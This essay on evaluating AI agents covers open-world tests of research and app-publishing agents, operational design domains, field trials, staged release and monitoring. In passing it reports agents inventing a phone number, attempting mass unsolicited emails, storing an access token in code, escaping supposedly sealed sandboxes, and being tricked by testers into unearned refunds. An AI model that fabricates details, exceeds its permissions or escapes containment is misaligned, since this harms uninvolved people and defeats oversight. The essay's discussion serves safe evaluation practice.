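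The team had to fix a fault in OpenClaw, but the agents did the rest of the engineering without human help. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashed machines and ran hundreds of experiments. But the original authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 on a scale of 1 to 6.

The agents' first ideas resembled those of the original authors, but the agents tested them on small, artificial or hand-picked data and gave them up too soon. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent tried several ways to detect changed data and, when these failed, argued that no such method could work, which the reviewer called "a huge leap". When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents added caveats instead of starting again. They also used less than half of their model budgets, and both papers exceeded the conference's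 page limit.

Most benchmarks of AI research ask an agent to improve a known measure, such as a model's training speed. They can't show whether an agent knows when a result is worth publishing or when to abandon an approach. Before seeing any results, nine of eleven collaborators expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors they couldn't fix. The rejections alone would have seemed to confirm this, but the logs showed that the agents had fixed nearly all of those errors.

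Two rejections are weak statistical evidence, because an agent that wrote an acceptable paper 30% of the time, the collaborators' median forecast, would fail twice in a row 49% of the time. The low grades and the similar mistakes in both runs are better evidence. Kirgis and colleagues also repeated the data-change question with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own harness. That agent used better data but made many of the same mistakes and spent its whole model budget in just over two days.

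The graders knew that AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Nobody gave human researchers the same six days, so the study has no baseline like the human fixes in METR's review of code. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace.

*Beyond Final Scores* (2026), a larger study by the Chinese company Meituan, reached a similar conclusion. It tested seven models on 36 long research and development tasks and found that their best solutions mainly adapted or combined known techniques. Results varied substantially between runs, which is a reason not to rely on the details of any single run. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer models, including Opus 5, so their result may not hold for long.

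### Objections and answers

The most obvious objection is the tiny sample. *Transect* (2026), a paper on long agent evaluations, explains that they are too expensive to repeat many times, so chance can affect their final scores. A single success rules out few possible success rates, since even an agent with a 5% chance of publishing an app will sometimes succeed on its first attempt.

Kapoor and colleagues reply that open-world evaluations are meant to show what an agent can do under favourable conditions, because that ability may soon become common. They accept that a best case is weak evidence of reliability. How much this limitation matters depends on who is using the result. Suppose each attempt costs $25, 5% succeed and polling costs almost nothing. A spammer would then pay about $500 for each published app and might be satisfied, so Apple has reason to take even one success seriously.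 A firm that needs its own app published next week would want to know the success rate. When repeated runs are affordable, Kapoor and colleagues recommend reporting the success rate for a given budget, or the chance of at least one success in many attempts.

Nobody can repeat these evaluations exactly, and different groups may get results that can't be compared. Kapoor and colleagues accept these limits in exchange for realism, and say the evaluations can't reliably rank models. They publish the logs so that others can check their interpretation, though logs can run to hundreds of millions of tokens and any reading may miss something.

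Human help also makes it hard to tell how much the agent contributed to a success. Kapoor and colleagues recommend recording when, why and how people intervened, but classifying each intervention still takes judgement. They attributed the OpenClaw crash to infrastructure and counted one avoidable intervention, whereas someone who blamed the agent would count two. A failure is more convincing evidence of an agent's limits when the agent had help. The research agents received a day's extension and a request to make their papers more readable, and the authors still rejected both papers.

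An agent may find a ready-made solution online, and an agent tested next year will have more solutions to find. Kapoor and colleagues note that benchmarks with web access have the same problem. Unpublished questions avoid this problem only until the papers appear, and one of the two papers is already public.

Both teams told their agents that they were being tested. Kapoor and colleagues argue that an agent that succeeds has shown the ability, whether or not it knew about the test, which seems right. But knowing may have changed how their agent worked. They had told it they would count unnecessary requests for help, and they suspect this encouraged it to invent the telephone number.

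### Risks to third parties

Testing in the open can harm people who never agreed to take part. Agents in AI Village, a project in which several agents pursue real-world goals, tried to send hundreds of unsolicited emails. If the App Store agent had invented a phone number that belonged to someone, Apple might have called that person. One of the research agents saved an access token, which works like a password, in its code repository. Sandboxes don't remove the risk entirely, since agents escaped from several supposedly sealed tests in 2026.

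The CRUX team stopped its dry runs before submission to avoid burdening Apple's reviewers. It checked on the agent daily, required human approval before the app's release, and told Apple about the result four weeks before publishing it. The team missed the invented number in its daily checks, so Kapoor and colleagues now recommend having a second agent watch the first and flag problems as they happen.

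Safeguards also limit what a test can show. If a person approves every refund during a trial, the trial can show which refunds the agent proposes but not what would happen if the agent paid them itself. The company should keep the approval step or run another test before removing it.

### Declaring the conditions

Open-world evaluations best show what an agent can do, but most buyers need to know how often it will succeed at ordinary work. Developers of self-driving cars make a similar problem more manageable by declaring where and when a car is meant to drive. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) defines an operational design domain as the conditions that an automated driving system, or one of its features, is designed to handle. These may include places, weather, times of day and types of road.

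The California Department of Motor Vehicles' list *Autonomous vehicle testing permit holders* gives examples of operating limits. It lists WeRide for daytime driving in San Jose and Santa Clara, in nothing worse than light rain, at 50 miles per hour. Zoox could drive day and night in clear conditions, light rain and fog, at 40 miles per hour in Foster City and 45 in part of San Francisco.

According to the University of York's *Defining the operating environment*, a developer who declares a vehicle's operating conditions must also show that the vehicle drives safely within them, detects when they no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state, for example by handing control to a human driver. A developer who can't show this may have to restrict the conditions further.

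The billing company could declare that its assistant handles only emails with an account number and no photograph, and passes everything else to staff. Software can easily check for an account number or an attachment. Detecting an unusual complaint or a patient fraudster is much harder. The research agents failed to find a general method for a related problem.

Even an imperfect detector of emails outside the declared conditions can narrow the uncertainty about the assistant's success rate. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 emails fall outside those conditions, and that the detector catches 80 of them but also flags 45 of the 900 ordinary ones. Staff then handle the 125 flagged emails and the assistant handles the other 875, of which 20 fall outside the conditions. If the assistant succeeds on 90% of the ordinary emails it handles, its success rate on the 875 is between about 88% and 90%, whatever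 happens with the other 20. Without the detector, the range would be 81% to 91%. However, the company needs examples of emails outside the conditions to measure how many the detector catches, and it has no examples of the kinds nobody has thought of.

*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) says that nobody can list every driving situation, so tests should cover all the essential ones within the operational design domain. Deciding which are essential still takes foresight. For example, a domain of "all hours and all weather" would have included moonrise at Thule, but that description wouldn't have led anyone to test for it.

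Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, proposes similar operating domains for general AI systems. She argues that without a defined domain, a general model has too many possible uses for its risks to be evaluated tractably. But developers sell such models for their breadth. A self-driving car can stay within a mapped area, but a chatbot often can't distinguish a novelist's question from a patient's. Defined domains therefore suit a particular product better than the model behind it.

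For agents, the conditions can also include permissions. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) gives the example of a robot that can move safely through a crowded hospital corridor but is not allowed to enter it at certain hours. If the robot acts outside its declared domain, its safety guarantees no longer hold, even if it is physically capable of the task. The billing company's £50 limit on refunds without approval is a permission of this kind.

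### Field trials and staged release

A field trial tests a system on real work with real users for a limited time. The medical-assistant trial was only partly a field trial, because its participants were real people with invented symptoms. Chowdhury and Kumar, in *Why AI evals need to reflect the real world*, recommend testing a product's specific workflows before release and during use, with data from real users. They run an evaluation business, and their article offers examples rather than measurements, but their advice follows from what benchmarks leave out.

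The safest design is to let the assistant draft replies that staff then check and send. This tests the drafts on real emails, but it can't show how customers would respond to an unchecked draft, because they never see one. A company could instead randomly assign some emails to the assistant and others to staff. If the assistant resolves 83% and the staff 92%, the assistant's shortfall is nine points rather than 17, because there are some problems that neither can resolve.

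Staged release extends a trial step by step. Waymo began testing cars without drivers in parts of Mountain View and four neighbouring towns, an area it knew well (Waymo, 2018). Its permit covered day and night driving, fog, light rain and roads with speed limits up to 65 miles per hour. The California DMV later authorised a commercial service in parts of San Francisco and San Mateo counties. According to Waymo, the DMV approved a new vehicle and an expansion to more of the state, including San Diego and Sacramento, in November 2025. Waymo (2026) describes an operating domain that includes freeways, rural roads, driveways and all speed limits. These documents cover what the company is allowed to do and do not show how safely its cars have driven, but they show a developer widening its claims in steps that a regulator can check.

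If the billing company uses its simplest emails for the first stage, mistakes will do less harm, but the company will learn little about how well it would do on harder ones. If it starts with a random 5% of all emails, it can forecast its success on the rest, but some customers with difficult problems will get bad answers.

Monitoring can find errors that are too rare to appear in a trial. If the assistant makes a serious error once in every 10,000 conversations, a trial of 1,000 conversations would miss it about 90% of the time, while 30,000 monitored conversations would include at least one such error about 95% of the time. Someone still has to notice the error, and by then it has already affected a customer. *Human-on-the-Bridge* (2026) says that logs are useful for finding failures that appear only in realistic conversations, but that they may under-represent rare, serious risks. It recommends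 combining logs with deliberate attacks.

Complaints alone are a poor way to monitor errors. If the assistant gets 20% of its answers wrong and one in five of the affected customers complains, only 4% of answers will lead to a complaint. Checking a random sample of answers avoids this undercount.

### A 90% score for a customer-service agent

Suppose the billing company is considering an agent that can also change accounts and pay refunds. The seller reports that the agent scored 90% on a benchmark of 500 tasks. The table lists each condition the benchmark held fixed and how the company handles it in a field trial.

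| Item | In the benchmark | In the field trial |
|---|---|---|
| Model and software | The seller's March version | The same version, which the company plans to use |
| Customers | A language model that always gives its account number | Real customers |
| Mix of requests | Ten kinds, with 50 tasks each | A random sample of incoming requests |
| Season | None | April and May |
| Account system | A copy, restored after each task | The live system, with outages and lasting changes |
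| Grader | A script that checks the final state of the account | Staff who read the conversation and check the account a week later |
| Dishonest customers | None | Any who turn up, and hired testers who adapt their attacks |

The trial has to vary the customers, the mix of requests, the account system and the grader, because the benchmark's versions of these differ from the company's. It should keep the model and software fixed, since the company will use those same versions. The trial lasts two months, so it can't cover winter. It also needs the hired testers, because a random sample of customers may not include a skilled fraudster.

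The company runs the trial on 600 requests, each from a different customer, while staff continue to approve refunds above £50. The agent resolves 498 requests, or 83%, with a 95% interval from 80% to 86%. Because several things changed at once, the company can't identify the cause of the seven-point drop from the benchmark using the scores alone, but the records provide some evidence.

| Requests | Number | Resolved | Success rate |
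|---|---|---|---|
| With an account number | 480 | 426 | 89% |
| Without an account number | 120 | 72 | 60% |
| All | 600 | 498 | 83% |

The company could add a form that requires an account number before the conversation starts. It shouldn't assume that the success rate will then rise to 89%, because customers who forget the number may also have harder problems or describe them less clearly. Another sample taken after the change would show how much the form helps.

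The hired testers find one trick that gets them a £40 refund they aren't owed. This proves that customers can cheat the agent, but it doesn't measure how often they will. The £50 limit doesn't cap the total loss if many people learn the trick, so the company should fix the fault and have the testers try again.

Before adding the form, the company can claim, "The March version resolved 83% of a random sample of requests in April and May, as judged by staff a week later. It ran in our software, with staff approving refunds above £50. We expect it to resolve between 80% and 86% of similar requests while these conditions last."

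The trial did not measure the model's success rate on January's heating complaints, the success rate of a new version of the model, or the success rate against a determined fraudster. In January, the company can check another 200 randomly chosen requests to estimate the winter success rate to within five or six percentage points.
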